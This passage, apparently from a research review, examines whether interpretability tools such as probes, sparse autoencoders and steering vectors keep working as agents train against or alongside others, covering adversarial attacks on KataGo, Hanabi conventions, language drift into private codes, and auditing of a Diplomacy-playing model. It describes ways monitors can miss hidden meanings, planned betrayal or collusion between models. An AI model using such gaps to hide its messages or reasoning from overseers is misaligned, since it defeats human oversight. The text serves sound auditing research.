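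The weakness even appeared in a network with no convolutional layers. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a design that can directly combine information from distant points on the board. It reached roughly the level of top human players, but a retrained ring attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. According to Tseng and colleagues, a design combining convolutional and transformer layers, tested in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable on a set of ring positions.

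These results are evidence against the idea that convolution alone causes the error. Self-play may be the cause, because rings seldom occur in normal games and the network gets little experience of them. If so, different networks could share the weakness but compute the wrong answer in different ways, much as the Core War programs converged in behaviour but not in code. The weakness would then be easier to predict from how a network was trained than from a circuit found in another network.

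But the description lasted partly because it is broad enough to cover rings of any size, anywhere on the board, with any kind of group inside. More specific descriptions, such as "KataGo loses to this attacker", became false within months. The broad one can't be used to predict which rings a given network will misjudge, and the defended networks handled many of them correctly.

The search method may also make the weakness look more persistent than it is. Several of the later attackers began as copies of earlier ring attackers, so they were likely to find another ring. One attacker that began from a checkpoint without the ring strategy still found a ring attack, which suggests that the starting point doesn't fully explain the result. Another attacker from the same checkpoint found the trick with the two stones instead.

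A correct account of the mechanism could be more useful than the broad description of the weakness, because it might predict which new rings would fool a particular network before anyone trained an attacker to find them, and it might show where to intervene. The layer-26 analysis has not yet done either. For now, the broad description has a longer record of correct predictions, which researchers extended by training new attackers rather than by examining the network's internals.

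## Evidence from agents that learn with changing partners

KataGo and its attackers had opposite interests, so each side gained by doing what the other was unprepared for. Partners in a cooperative game share one reward, and each does best when the other can predict its actions. In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play that converges reaches an equilibrium, and a player who follows its part of that equilibrium does no worse on average against a stranger than against the opponent it trained with. A cooperative game can have many equally good but incompatible equilibria, so an agent that learned one may fail badly with a partner that learned another.

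This creates a new way for an interpretability finding to fail, since a signal that an auditor interprets correctly in one team may mean the opposite in the next.

### A game with two signals

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, use a small game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can turn a light on or leave it off, and Bob then guesses the animal. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can instead spend 5 points to remove the wall, which leaves the team with a certain 5. (Either player can also end the game for a point or less.)

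Nothing in the rules links the light to either animal, so there are two possible conventions.

| | Bob takes "on" to mean cat | Bob takes "on" to mean dog |
|---|---|---|
| Alice turns it on for a cat | 10 | −10 |
| Alice turns it on for a dog | −10 | 10 |

Two teams that train separately can both score 10 in every game. If they chose opposite conventions and then swap Bobs, both new teams score −10. When Alice meets a stranger who shares her convention with probability p, signalling scores 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average. This beats the safe option's score of 5 only if p is above 0.75. Without any prior agreement, p is 0.5 and signalling scores 0 on average.

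Suppose an auditor fits a probe on the first Bob to predict "Bob will guess cat", and the probe works by detecting the light. In a second Bob with the same early layers but the opposite convention, the probe detects the light just as well, but its prediction is wrong every time. The same probe labelled "the light is on" would have transferred perfectly.

Within a team, the convention is quite stable. If one player switches alone, the team's payoff falls from 10 to −10, so training discourages switching. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a successful strategy gives the opponent a reason to switch to one that beats it. A finding about a cooperative team might therefore hold through a lot of further training but fail as soon as the partner changes.

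Language models have the same difficulty even without being trained together. In one game from Hayler and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to signal a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each model's written reasoning described its own choice as the usual or natural one.

### Conventions in Hanabi

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how well self-play agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they share information by giving a limited number of hints about colour or number. The researchers trained 12 agents by the same self-play method, varying only the random seed and some details of the network. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with one another, which the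 researchers call cross-play.

The agents had developed private meanings for hints. One agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another took the same hint to mean "play the second card".

Other-play is a change to training that makes such conventions useless. In each game, the agent's partner is a copy of itself that sees a randomly relabelled version of the game. The agent maximises

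the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours. A convention that depends on blue fails if the partner sees red. In Cat & Dog, φ would swap "on" and "off" half the time, so signalling would earn nothing on average and the agent would learn to remove the wall.

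Other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed the score with familiar partners. Adding a training task in which the agent predicted whether its cards were playable raised the cross-play score to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent.

Shuffling the colours removes only the conventions that depend on particular colours. One other-play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works under any shuffle. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends other-play with learned symmetries, which cover equivalences other than simple relabelling.

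Hu and colleagues tabulated which actions tended to follow which, but they didn't probe the networks. If other-play removes arbitrary meanings, an auditor's labels for hints should carry over better between agents trained with it. Someone could test this with existing Hanabi agents.

### Codes that drift while the score rises

Separately trained Hanabi agents never had a common code. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) gave two agents a common code that people already understood, English, and tracked how joint training changed it. The first agent translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German. They learned their languages separately, then trained together on image captions. The first agent's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, so nothing rewarded good English.

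The researchers scored translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Training | French to English | French to German, through both agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents learn | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with added rewards for fluent English and for matching the image | 26.24 | 27.86 |

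When both agents learned freely, the team's score rose by half while the quality of its English fell by more than half. In one run, "punk" came to mean "child", though no training data linked the two words. Among 35 captions whose English reference contained "child", the first agent wrote "punk" in 15, and the second agent still produced the German for "child".

This plausibly began when the first agent happened to use "punk" for a child a few times, and the second agent, which was also learning, came to translate it correctly. After that, the first agent lost nothing by using the word more often. A change at one end of the channel is harmless if the other end undoes it, as with the rotated hidden layer in the disc game.

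The English references served as a fixed dictionary that was correct at the start, so this experiment resembles a frozen-probe test on co-adapting agents, with words in place of activations. Changed meanings account for only part of the fall in BLEU, because the agent also became ungrammatical and repetitive, ending one message with the word "table" six times in a row.

The agents didn't need to abandon English to improve. They achieved about three-quarters of their gain when only the second agent learned, and the version with added rewards did better on both measures. An auditor can't tell from a rising score whether an old dictionary still works.

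Messages can also gain hidden meanings while remaining correct English. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker to describe one of two images so that a listener could pick it out. When both agents learned from scratch, the listener picked correctly in 98% of difficult cases, while people who read the same messages did no better than chance.

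In a stricter test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target image, so every message was fluent and true. When only the component that chose the captions learned from the reward, people picked the right image slightly more often than the trained listener did, 92% of the time compared with 88%. When both agents' image-processing networks learned as well, the trained listener reached 96% and people fell to 88%, though an auditor who read only the messages would have found nothing wrong with them. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images, and the listener still picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had attached an extra meaning to the phrase, such as the hat's colour or the brightness of the image, but they didn't identify what it was.

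One remedy is to train the speaker with a fixed listener that has already learned from human captions. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes this as largely preventing drift in meaning, although a speaker can still learn to exploit statistical quirks of the listener. Lazaridou and colleagues found that, compared with joint training, the fixed listener raised people's success from 69% to 75% for one kind of speaker but lowered it from 71% to 68% for another.

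Neither drift experiment examined activations. Whether language models could use private codes to collude is a separate question, taken up later.

### Probing agents that learned together

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents together to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. They then fitted linear probes to each agent's activations to predict which landmark each of the others would end up covering.

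After ordinary joint training, the probes did suspiciously well. The agents had divided up the landmarks by habit, and the third agent went to landmark 3 in 99% of successful games. A probe could therefore almost always be right about those games by giving that answer, regardless of the activations.

The habits hurt performance with new partners. Matiisen and colleagues replaced two of the three agents with simple ones that always went to fixed landmarks. When the simple agents left landmark 3 free, the team covered all the landmarks in 78% of games. This fell to 5% when they left landmark 1 free and 2% when they left landmark 2 free.

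The researchers then randomised the order of the agents in every training game, so none could rely on a particular partner's habits. Probes on the first hidden layer were now right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and were more accurate than probes on the raw observations. This accuracy is lower than before, but it is much better evidence that the agents represented one another's goals. The result also suggests that auditors should compare any probe of a partner's intentions with the best constant guess. A probe that has learned only the partner's habits will fail when the partner changes, even if the audited network is unchanged.

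*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined agents that learn together through a single shared network. When the agents rarely tried random actions, the network's activations for cooperative and uncooperative choices lay in partly separate regions. With more random exploration, the cooperative region shrank and became unstable, and cooperation collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse to the loss of stable representations, but the collapse could also have caused that loss, because training may not maintain a distinct representation of cooperating in a network that seldom cooperates.

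### Reading a partner's skill from memory

The most detailed evidence about how agents represent their partners comes from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and deliver as much soup as they can. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with partners that differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served soup. These speeds depended on how many steps a partner had to wait between actions, which was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in testing.

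The agent couldn't observe these speeds directly. Its recurrent network carried a memory of 128 numbers from each step to the next. An extra action let the agent decide which of the two jobs its partner did. Its training objective included no term for modeling the partner.

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this agent with two others. One had trained with a single partner, and the other with the full range of partners but without being able to choose their jobs. The researchers recorded each agent's memory during games with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, playing 20 games per combination. They then trained linear probes to predict the partner's two speeds from the agent's memory, averaged from the start of the game to a given moment.

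At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. They improved as the game went on, and did best for the agent that trained with varied partners and could choose those partners' jobs. They did worst for the agent that trained with varied partners but could not influence them, worse even than for the agent that trained with only one partner.

So varied partners were not enough. The researchers argue that an agent learns to represent a partner's skill when it can use the information. But control over the partner also provides more information, because an agent that can move its partner between jobs can observe both speeds. In the condition without control, the partner apparently changed jobs halfway through, so the agent may have had no evidence about one of the two speeds for part of the time. The comparison also uses few networks, because the researchers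 kept only the best of five training runs for each layout.

The probe was trained on 16 games with each partner and tested on another 4 with the same partner. The results therefore show that the agent's memory distinguishes these 46 partners by speed, but not whether the probe would work on a new partner. The agent itself played well with partners it had not encountered before.

In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the agent's partner halfway through a 600-step game. The agent, which had met such swaps in training, began with a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, then got one with the opposite strengths. In all three layouts, the rate of soup deliveries recovered after the swap, and the agent moved its new partner mostly to serving. On a two-dimensional map of the agent's memory, the states after the swap roughly matched those from games in which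 the partner had been a fast server throughout. A probe fitted to games with constant partners might therefore keep working after a swap, but the researchers didn't test one, and such maps distort distances.

A third version of the agent could observe only its own square of the kitchen. It still delivered 9.43 soups per game with new partners, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with a single partner. These scores don't measure how the agent represented its new partners.

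All the partners in these experiments followed fixed policies, so the study tests what happens when an agent meets new partners, not when both sides learn. A partner that was also learning might get faster at whichever job the agent kept giving it, and the agent's estimate of the partner's skill would then be out of date. The researchers also did not alter the memory to see whether the agent relied on it when assigning jobs.

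An informal write-up, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)*, describes an attempt to apply Bush and colleagues' Sokoban methods to two agents that trained together. On a 9×7 grid, each agent headed for one of three corridors without being told the other's goal. A probe for the partner's corridor had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.344, about chance, at the start of a game and 0.903 by the fifth step. Adding the probe's vectors to the activations hardly changed the agent's behavior, and only one of the three vectors had a larger effect than a random vector.

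The method failed in Overcooked, where the agents compressed the whole kitchen into 64 numbers, with no separate activations for each square. Injecting a direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the author couldn't tell which dish it referred to or who was holding it. The author also acknowledges a problem with the grid result. One network controlled both agents, so each may have predicted the other from what it would have done itself.

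### Whether varied partners make features more general

These studies suggest the testable hypothesis that training with more varied partners makes an agent's representation of its partner more general, so that a probe fitted with some partners also works with others. As with varied opponents, the agent can no longer rely on one partner's habits the way Matiisen and colleagues' agents did. The Capture the Flag agents' single neuron for a teammate holding the flag also developed under population training.

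*Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, by Ostrow, Yang and Seo, provides the clearest case of a frozen probe that kept working. The researchers trained a recurrent agent on matching pennies, in which two players each choose one of two options, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The agent trained against 310 computer opponents, with a new one every 150 rounds. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to the agent's activations to identify its opponent, had the agent play 450 rounds against others, and then brought back the familiar types. Fifty rounds later, the same classifier identified them with 100% accuracy.

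They also pushed the activations from the region for one opponent into the region for another, and the agent's rewards fell to chance. This is some evidence of causal validity. It would be stronger if they had shown that the agent began to play as if it faced the other opponent, or that a push of the same size in a random direction lowered rewards less.

Of 193 opponents of unfamiliar kinds, 129 produced activations close to those for some familiar opponent. Another 42 matched neither a familiar opponent nor a familiar category, and their activations often lay at the edge of the usual range. A classifier that has labels only for familiar opponents must assign one of those labels to every unfamiliar opponent. Ostrow and colleagues didn't fit the same classifier to an agent trained on fewer opponents, so we can't tell whether their classifier kept working because the agent had trained against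 varied opponents.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested a frozen classifier on a new kind of partner. They trained an Overcooked agent in many different kitchens with partners saved early, midway and late in their own training. A linear classifier could identify which of the three stages a partner came from using the agent's internal state, and it became more accurate as a game went on. The same analysis of an agent trained by self-play in many kitchens didn't show this pattern.

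The researchers then applied the same classifiers, unchanged, to games with human players. On average, people classified as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked, but the relationship was loose, and experience is only a rough guide to skill. The comparison with the self-play agent doesn't isolate the effect of varied partners, because the new agent had also learned to predict the next state of the game. That task could have made its partner's skill easier to detect even without varied partners.

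Training with more partners does not always help agents play with unfamiliar ones. Matiisen and colleagues found that shuffling helped, but training with several versions of each teammate did not. Hu and colleagues trained a population of Hanabi agents and still got poor cross-play. A population whose members all adapt to one another can develop shared habits, so the number of partners matters less than whether they differ in ways the agent must account for.

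More variety might even make some features harder to read. In *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions*, Dai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to represent what pairs of recordings of pushed objects had in common. When paired objects shared only their mass, a linear probe predicted mass with an R² of 0.527. When they shared both mass and drag, the R² for drag rose from 0.308 to 0.925, but the R² for mass fell to 0.071. The experiment used objects rather than partners, but a network with limited capacity might similarly represent one trait of its partners at the expense of another.

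The evidence so far supports the claim mainly for decodability, and only where the agent could use what it learned about its partner. No study has compared how well frozen probes transfer to new partners in agents trained with few partners and in agents trained with many. Researchers could run a first test on Mon-Williams and colleagues' recordings, without further training, by fitting a probe on 40 of the 46 partners and testing it on the other six. They would do this separately for the agent trained with varied partners and the agent trained with a single partner. If the claim is right, the probe should lose less accuracy on the six new partners for the agent trained with varied partners. Researchers could then let the partners resume learning, first with the agent's weights frozen and then with both sides learning, and run the same probes again.

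## Before-and-after tests on language models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the game studies fitted a new probe to every network, so they don't show whether an old probe would have kept working. A few studies of language models come closer to testing this. They generally feed the same text to a model before and after reinforcement learning and apply the same SAE or steering vector to both versions, so only the weights differ.

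The training task is usually a maths or programming problem with an answer that software can check. The model writes several solutions, the software marks them right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to produce the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the right solutions. The model works alone, and the problems don't adapt to it.

### A dictionary frozen before training

*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE to produce part of the training signal, so the SAE had to stay valid during training. Ordinary methods give every token in a solution the same credit, even filler words. Zhao and colleagues gave extra credit to tokens whose SAE features looked more like those in correct solutions to the same problem than those in incorrect ones.

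They fitted the SAE to one layer of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small public model, as it processed ordinary web text. The SAE had 65,536 features, of which about eight were active on a typical token. They then froze the SAE and trained the model for 250 steps with two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and GSPO. Afterwards, they ran the same maths and code solutions through the original and final models.

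| Text | Model | Reconstruction similarity | Original top 1,000 features still in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Original | 0.957 | 100% |
| Maths | After GRPO | 0.932 | 94.3% |
| Maths | After GSPO | 0.940 | 94.8% |
| Code | Original | 0.952 | 100% |
| Code | After GRPO | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| Code | After GSPO | 0.949 | 97.1% |

Reconstruction similarity is the cosine of the angle between the real activations and the SAE's rebuilt version, averaged over tokens. The top 1,000 features are the ones active most often.

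A cosine close to 1 can make a change look smaller than it is. If the cosine is c, then 1 − c² is the share of the activations' squared length that lies at right angles to the reconstruction. On maths text, this share rose from about 8% to 13% with GRPO, so the part the SAE missed grew by more than half. On code, it rose only from about 9% to 11%.

The frozen SAE still held up far better than McCann's, which by the end of a language model's initial training did worse than predicting the average activation. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because cosine similarity can stay high when all the activations share a large common component. But the difference makes sense, since Zhao and colleagues started from a fully trained model and trained it for only 250 more steps.

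Zhao and colleagues also penalised the model for moving too far from its original output probabilities, which may have helped keep the features in place. The effect of including the SAE in the training signal is less clear. It could have stabilised the features or rewarded the model for changing them. They give no stability figures for a model trained without this signal, so we can't tell how well the SAE would have survived ordinary reinforcement learning.

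### What a high overlap can hide

The overlap figure depends on how often each feature is active, not on when. Suppose a feature responds to 2% of tokens before training, all where the model checks its work, and to a different 2% after training, all at the start of paragraphs. Its place in the ranking and the overlap would not change. Comparing the feature's activity token by token on the same text would reveal the difference.

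The overlap doesn't measure causal validity either, because it involves no intervention on the features.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether their token scores tracked errors by having another language model edit single steps in solutions written by the original model. Introducing an error lowered the score of the edited tokens by 0.58 standard deviations on average, and fixing one raised it by 0.16. They don't report this test for the final models. Repeating it on those models would show whether the scores still tracked errors after training, although it wouldn't test each feature separately.

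With GRPO, the model that used the SAE signal led the ordinary one on the training problems by 8.9 percentage points after two hours and by 6.5 points at the end, after nearly six hours. The signal was evidently useful early on, which is indirect evidence that the SAE was informative then. But the lead had stopped growing, so it doesn't show that the SAE was still informative later.

Rare features are the largest gap for a safety audit. The top 1,000 make up only 1.5% of the SAE's features, so the other 64,536 could all have changed meaning without affecting the overlap. A feature for planning to deceive someone might hardly ever be active on maths or code. The similarity score wouldn't help much because it is an average, and would fall by only about 0.001 if the SAE failed completely on one token in a thousand.

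The overlap can also exaggerate change. A feature ranked 990th may drop out of the top 1,000 because it became slightly less common, even if it still means the same thing.

### A dictionary shared by every checkpoint

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed individual features through training. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model that they trained on maths problems for 600 steps, saving a checkpoint every 50. They fitted a single SAE to activations pooled from all 13 checkpoints, including the original model, so each of the SAE's 12,288 features had the same direction at every checkpoint.

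Unlike the SAE in the previous experiment, this one was fitted to activations from the end of training. It can show which directions became more or less active, but not whether an SAE fitted only to the original model would still have worked after training. An auditor couldn't build an SAE like this one during training, because the later checkpoints wouldn't exist yet. But it can include features that first appear late in training, which an SAE fitted at the start would probably miss.

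Du and colleagues calculated how much each feature's average activation changed between the original and final models. About ten features accounted for most of the change. Those that became more active responded to arithmetic symbols, mathematical markup, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that became less active responded to the objects and units in a problem, or to connecting phrases.

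The change was also concentrated near the model's output. The researchers used a separate SAE for each of five layers and found that the largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer they examined. They give much larger values for some layer-27 features elsewhere, apparently on a different scale, so the comparison between layers is more useful than the exact numbers. A probe on an early layer might therefore keep working longer than one near the output, but the researchers didn't test this.

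Du and colleagues also divided the number of features active in both the original and a later model by the number active in either. This ratio fell steadily from 1 to 0.716. If the two sets were the same size, about 83% of the original features were still active at the end. On the same scale, Zhao and colleagues' overlaps of 94.3% to 97.1% correspond to ratios of 0.89 to 0.94.

The two studies used different models, layers and training runs, so the gap has no single explanation. Du and colleagues also took their main measurements only at the last token of each prompt, before the model began its answer. The share of variation in the activations that their SAE left unexplained was stable, at 52% at the start and 54% at the end, but that unexplained variation could have changed unnoticed.

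A second run did not always change the same features. Across four reinforcement learning algorithms, the changes in feature activity had an average correlation of 0.42. The features that became less active were more consistent than those that became more active. Changing the design of the SAE also changed the directions it found. Among designs with few features active at once, the directions that training strengthened most had a cosine similarity of about 0.30 to their closest matches, compared with 0.05 for random directions. The broad description that formatting became more active is therefore more reliable than a list of specific features.

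### Whether the features that moved affected the answers

The reward required a correct answer in a particular format. Du and colleagues therefore scored each model in three ways, and also tested the original model after adding the directions that training had strengthened.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Required format, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
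| Original with the directions added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Training mostly taught the model to present answers it could often already find, and adding the directions reproduced this effect. The paper's abstract says steering recovered about 80% of the gain, though in this comparison the steered model slightly outscored the trained one. Random directions did not produce the same peak. The result also depended on the strength of the steering, since doubling it destroyed the model's ability to answer.

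This shows that the directions could affect behaviour before training strengthened them. The test of causal validity is incomplete because the researchers don't report adding the same vectors to the trained model.

Du and colleagues got a less symmetrical result when they looked for features involved in arithmetic. Removing these features from the trained model lowered its accuracy on grade-school word problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. But forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the original model raised its accuracy by at most 6 points, whereas training raised it by about 34.

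The trained model needed these features, but activating them in the original model didn't give it the same ability. Du and colleagues suggest that the model has to sustain the computation as it writes. The features stayed active throughout the trained model's answers but faded during the original's. An auditor who tested a feature only by adding it to the original model might have concluded that it was unimportant.

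The researchers don't report removing the arithmetic features from the original model, so we don't know whether the importance of these features changed during training. Causal tests on larger models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, were inconclusive, but the shift towards formatting appeared in all three model sizes.

In one run, after heavy training, the model's solutions to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because it had learned to give the answer without any working. It still wrote solutions of normal length to problems it had not trained on, so an auditor who used only new problems would have missed this change, even with a perfectly reliable tool.

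### Vectors moved between related models

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested whether steering vectors trained in one language model would work in another. They used reinforcement learning to train one vector for each layer of a model while keeping all its other weights fixed, which improved the model's scores on maths problems. They then added the vectors, unchanged, to other models from the same family.

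They measured transfer by the normalised gain:

(score with borrowed vectors − score without vectors) / (score with its own vectors − score without vectors)

A value of 1 means the borrowed vectors worked as well as the model's own, 0 means they had no effect, and a negative value means they did harm. Each row in the table names the version that supplied the vectors and the version that received them, and each column is a model family.

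| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Base to maths | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Instruct to maths | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Maths to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Maths to instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Thirteen of the 14 transfers between different models had positive values, with a median of 0.34 across all 14. The transferred vectors usually lost most, but not all, of their effect.

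The first two rows are closest to an auditor's problem, because developers made the instruct and maths versions by training a base model further. Vectors found in the base model kept 32% to 94% of the benefit in those versions. However, those versions also had a lot of other training, so these aren't before-and-after tests of a single reinforcement learning run.

The negative result, −0.34, reflects a loss of only about one percentage point. The 7B instruct model scored 35.8% without vectors, 38.9% with its own vectors and 34.8% with the maths model's vectors. The loss is divided by the gain of about three points from the model's own vectors, which gives −0.34. The value of 0.05 corresponds to a rise from 14.3% to 15.8%, well within the variation between evaluation runs.

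The prompt template, the fixed wording and markers placed around each problem, mattered as much as the weights. The 0.74 for the Llama instruct model came from a test that used the base model's template. When Sinii and colleagues used a different template for the instruct model, the base model's vectors no longer helped, and its score went from 11.8% to 11.7%. Instruct vectors trained with that template also barely helped the base model.

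Part of the original gain may therefore have come from helping the instruct model cope with an unfamiliar template. Without vectors, the instruct model scored only 3.3% with the base model's template. In a separate analysis of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added only at the last layer worked mainly by making the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt instead produced about three-quarters of the improvement.

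If a vector trained on one model also improves another model's score, that is still only weak evidence that the two models share a mechanism. Sinii and colleagues found that vectors trained at different layers of one model could give similar improvements while pushing the activations in nearly unrelated directions. They didn't analyse how the transferred vectors worked in their new models, or compare them with random vectors of the same size.

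### Recomputing the tool after each change

Refitting a steering tool to every new model avoids the problem of transfer, but it doesn't test whether a tool fitted before training still works afterwards. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images into movements. For each task, they recorded the activations in 15 attempts and compared the successes with the failures.

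The method first measures how much the successful attempts vary along each direction in the activations. A direction with variance v gets the weight

v / (v + 1/α²)

where α is a setting that controls how much variation counts as large. With α = 1, a variance of 9 gives a weight of 0.9, and a variance of 1/9 gives 0.1. The method calculates weights for the failures in the same way. If the successes and failures vary along the same set of directions, the combined weight for each direction is

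1 / (1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1)

where s is its weight in the successes and f its weight in the failures. A direction with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 gets 0.82. If both are 0.9, it gets only 0.10, because it doesn't distinguish success from failure. During steering, the method shrinks the activations most along the directions with the lowest combined weights.

The method fits its weights to attempts by the policy it is about to steer. On ten long household tasks in simulation, it raised one policy's average success rate from 43% to 80%. Miao and colleagues also report consistent gains at several stages of another policy's training. If they refitted the weights at each stage, this result shows that the method survives further training, but not whether any particular set of weights does. The directions for success could have changed completely between stages, and refitting would have found the new ones.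 A monitor that has to work immediately after an update couldn't rely on refitting, because there may be no new successes and failures to fit it to.

Miao and colleagues reused weights across tasks without changing the policy. The benefit of these transfers correlated with the overlap between activations from failures in the two tasks, at 0.30 and 0.49 in two sets of tasks. The size of the gains is doubtful, since one task with a listed success rate of 60% is reported to have gained 80 percentage points. This tests a tool on new situations in the same network, so it doesn't show whether the tool would still work if the network's weights changed.

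### A baseline for the effect of co-adaptation

None of the models in these experiments trained against an opponent that was also learning. The language-model results come from single agents working mainly on maths or code, with a fixed standard for a correct answer. They give a rough baseline for how far ordinary training moves features, against which any added effect of co-adaptation can be measured. If a frozen SAE lost a little accuracy during self-play, that alone wouldn't show that the opponent caused the loss, because Zhao and colleagues saw a small loss without an opponent.

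A direct comparison could train three copies of the same language model, the first on a fixed set of problems, the second on problems from a frozen challenger, and the third on problems from a challenger that kept learning. All three would use the same learning rate, number of updates and penalty for moving away from the original model. Researchers would run one SAE, fitted before training, on the same stored text at every checkpoint. Greater loss in the third copy than in the second would be evidence that the challenger's learning had an effect.

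They would also need text chosen to activate rare features, and interventions on the same features at each checkpoint. Otherwise, the comparison would miss what the top-1,000 overlap misses. Training on Diplomacy, a negotiation board game discussed in the next section, is closer to this multi-agent setting than training on maths.

The timing of the changes could be as informative as their size. In Du and colleagues' main run, features that became more active made about 86% of their total increase in the first 50 of 600 steps. If an opponent keeps creating new demands, the third copy's features might keep changing long after the first copy's have settled. But the learning rate fell during that run, and the model began to improve again when Du and colleagues continued training at a constant rate. Features that seem settled may therefore still be changing, but more slowly because the updates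 are smaller. Researchers would have to keep the learning rate constant to see whether an opponent prolongs the change.

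## Evidence from language models that play and work with one another

When language models negotiate, attack one another or share work, each model's inputs depend on what the others write. Most studies of interacting models keep the weights of some or all of the models fixed. The main exception trained an attacker and a defender together, but its results cover only what the models wrote, not their activations.

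### Reading a training run from the outside

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and make and break agreements by sending one another messages. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to play it. They did two training runs with GRPO, each with 25 updates of 128 games, which produced 6,400 game records in total. The model improved in one run and stopped improving in the other. Its main reward was 1 point for each supply centre (a territory that counts towards winning) it gained, minus 1 for each it lost. It also earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement phases.

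The researchers fed the text of the games to a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and ran a publicly available SAE with about 262,000 features on Gemma's activations. They did not look at the trained model's own activations. The text included the player's written reasoning, messages and orders. For each feature, they calculated how closely its activity on the player's text followed the training step. The main analysis used 900 records from the successful run.

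Many features meant little on their own, so a language model grouped those with similar explanations. One group covered royal titles and references to Napoleon. For comparison, other language models summarised the games and proposed trends based on the summaries.

Gemma and its SAE received no further training, so the same passage activates the same features whether it comes from the first update or the last. This isn't guaranteed when a frozen SAE is applied to the model being trained, as the small losses in Zhao and colleagues' experiment showed.

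However, the features belong to Gemma and describe only what the player wrote. If the player had planned a betrayal several turns before writing about it, this method would have missed the plan. Two peace offers with the same wording would activate the same features even if only one was sincere. A fixed model can also misinterpret words whose meaning has changed. For example, Lee and colleagues' translation agents began using "punk" to mean a child.

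### Descriptions that sounded useful

To test the proposed trends, Yan and colleagues showed language-model judges two short extracts, one from the first five updates and one from the last five, and asked which came later. The judges answered once without help and once after reading a hypothesis, for example that the player increasingly adopts an imperial persona. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses for helpfulness and clarity, and 32 volunteers did the judges' task with 18 of the hypotheses.

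| Source of the hypotheses | Helped the judges | Developers' rating for helpfulness (0–1) | Developers' rating for clarity (0–1) | Helped the volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 26 of 29 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 | 0.63 | 0.72 | Not tested |
| Text summaries | 3 of 14 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1 of 6 |

The developers gave the text summaries the highest ratings, but five of the six summary hypotheses made volunteers less accurate. Volunteers were right 48% of the time without a hypothesis, but only 25% of the time when given the hypothesis that the player became more deceptive. Summaries describe trends over whole games, so a 250-token extract may contain too little evidence of a trend. The figures for individual hypotheses are rough because the volunteers gave only 277 answers in total, about 15 per hypothesis.

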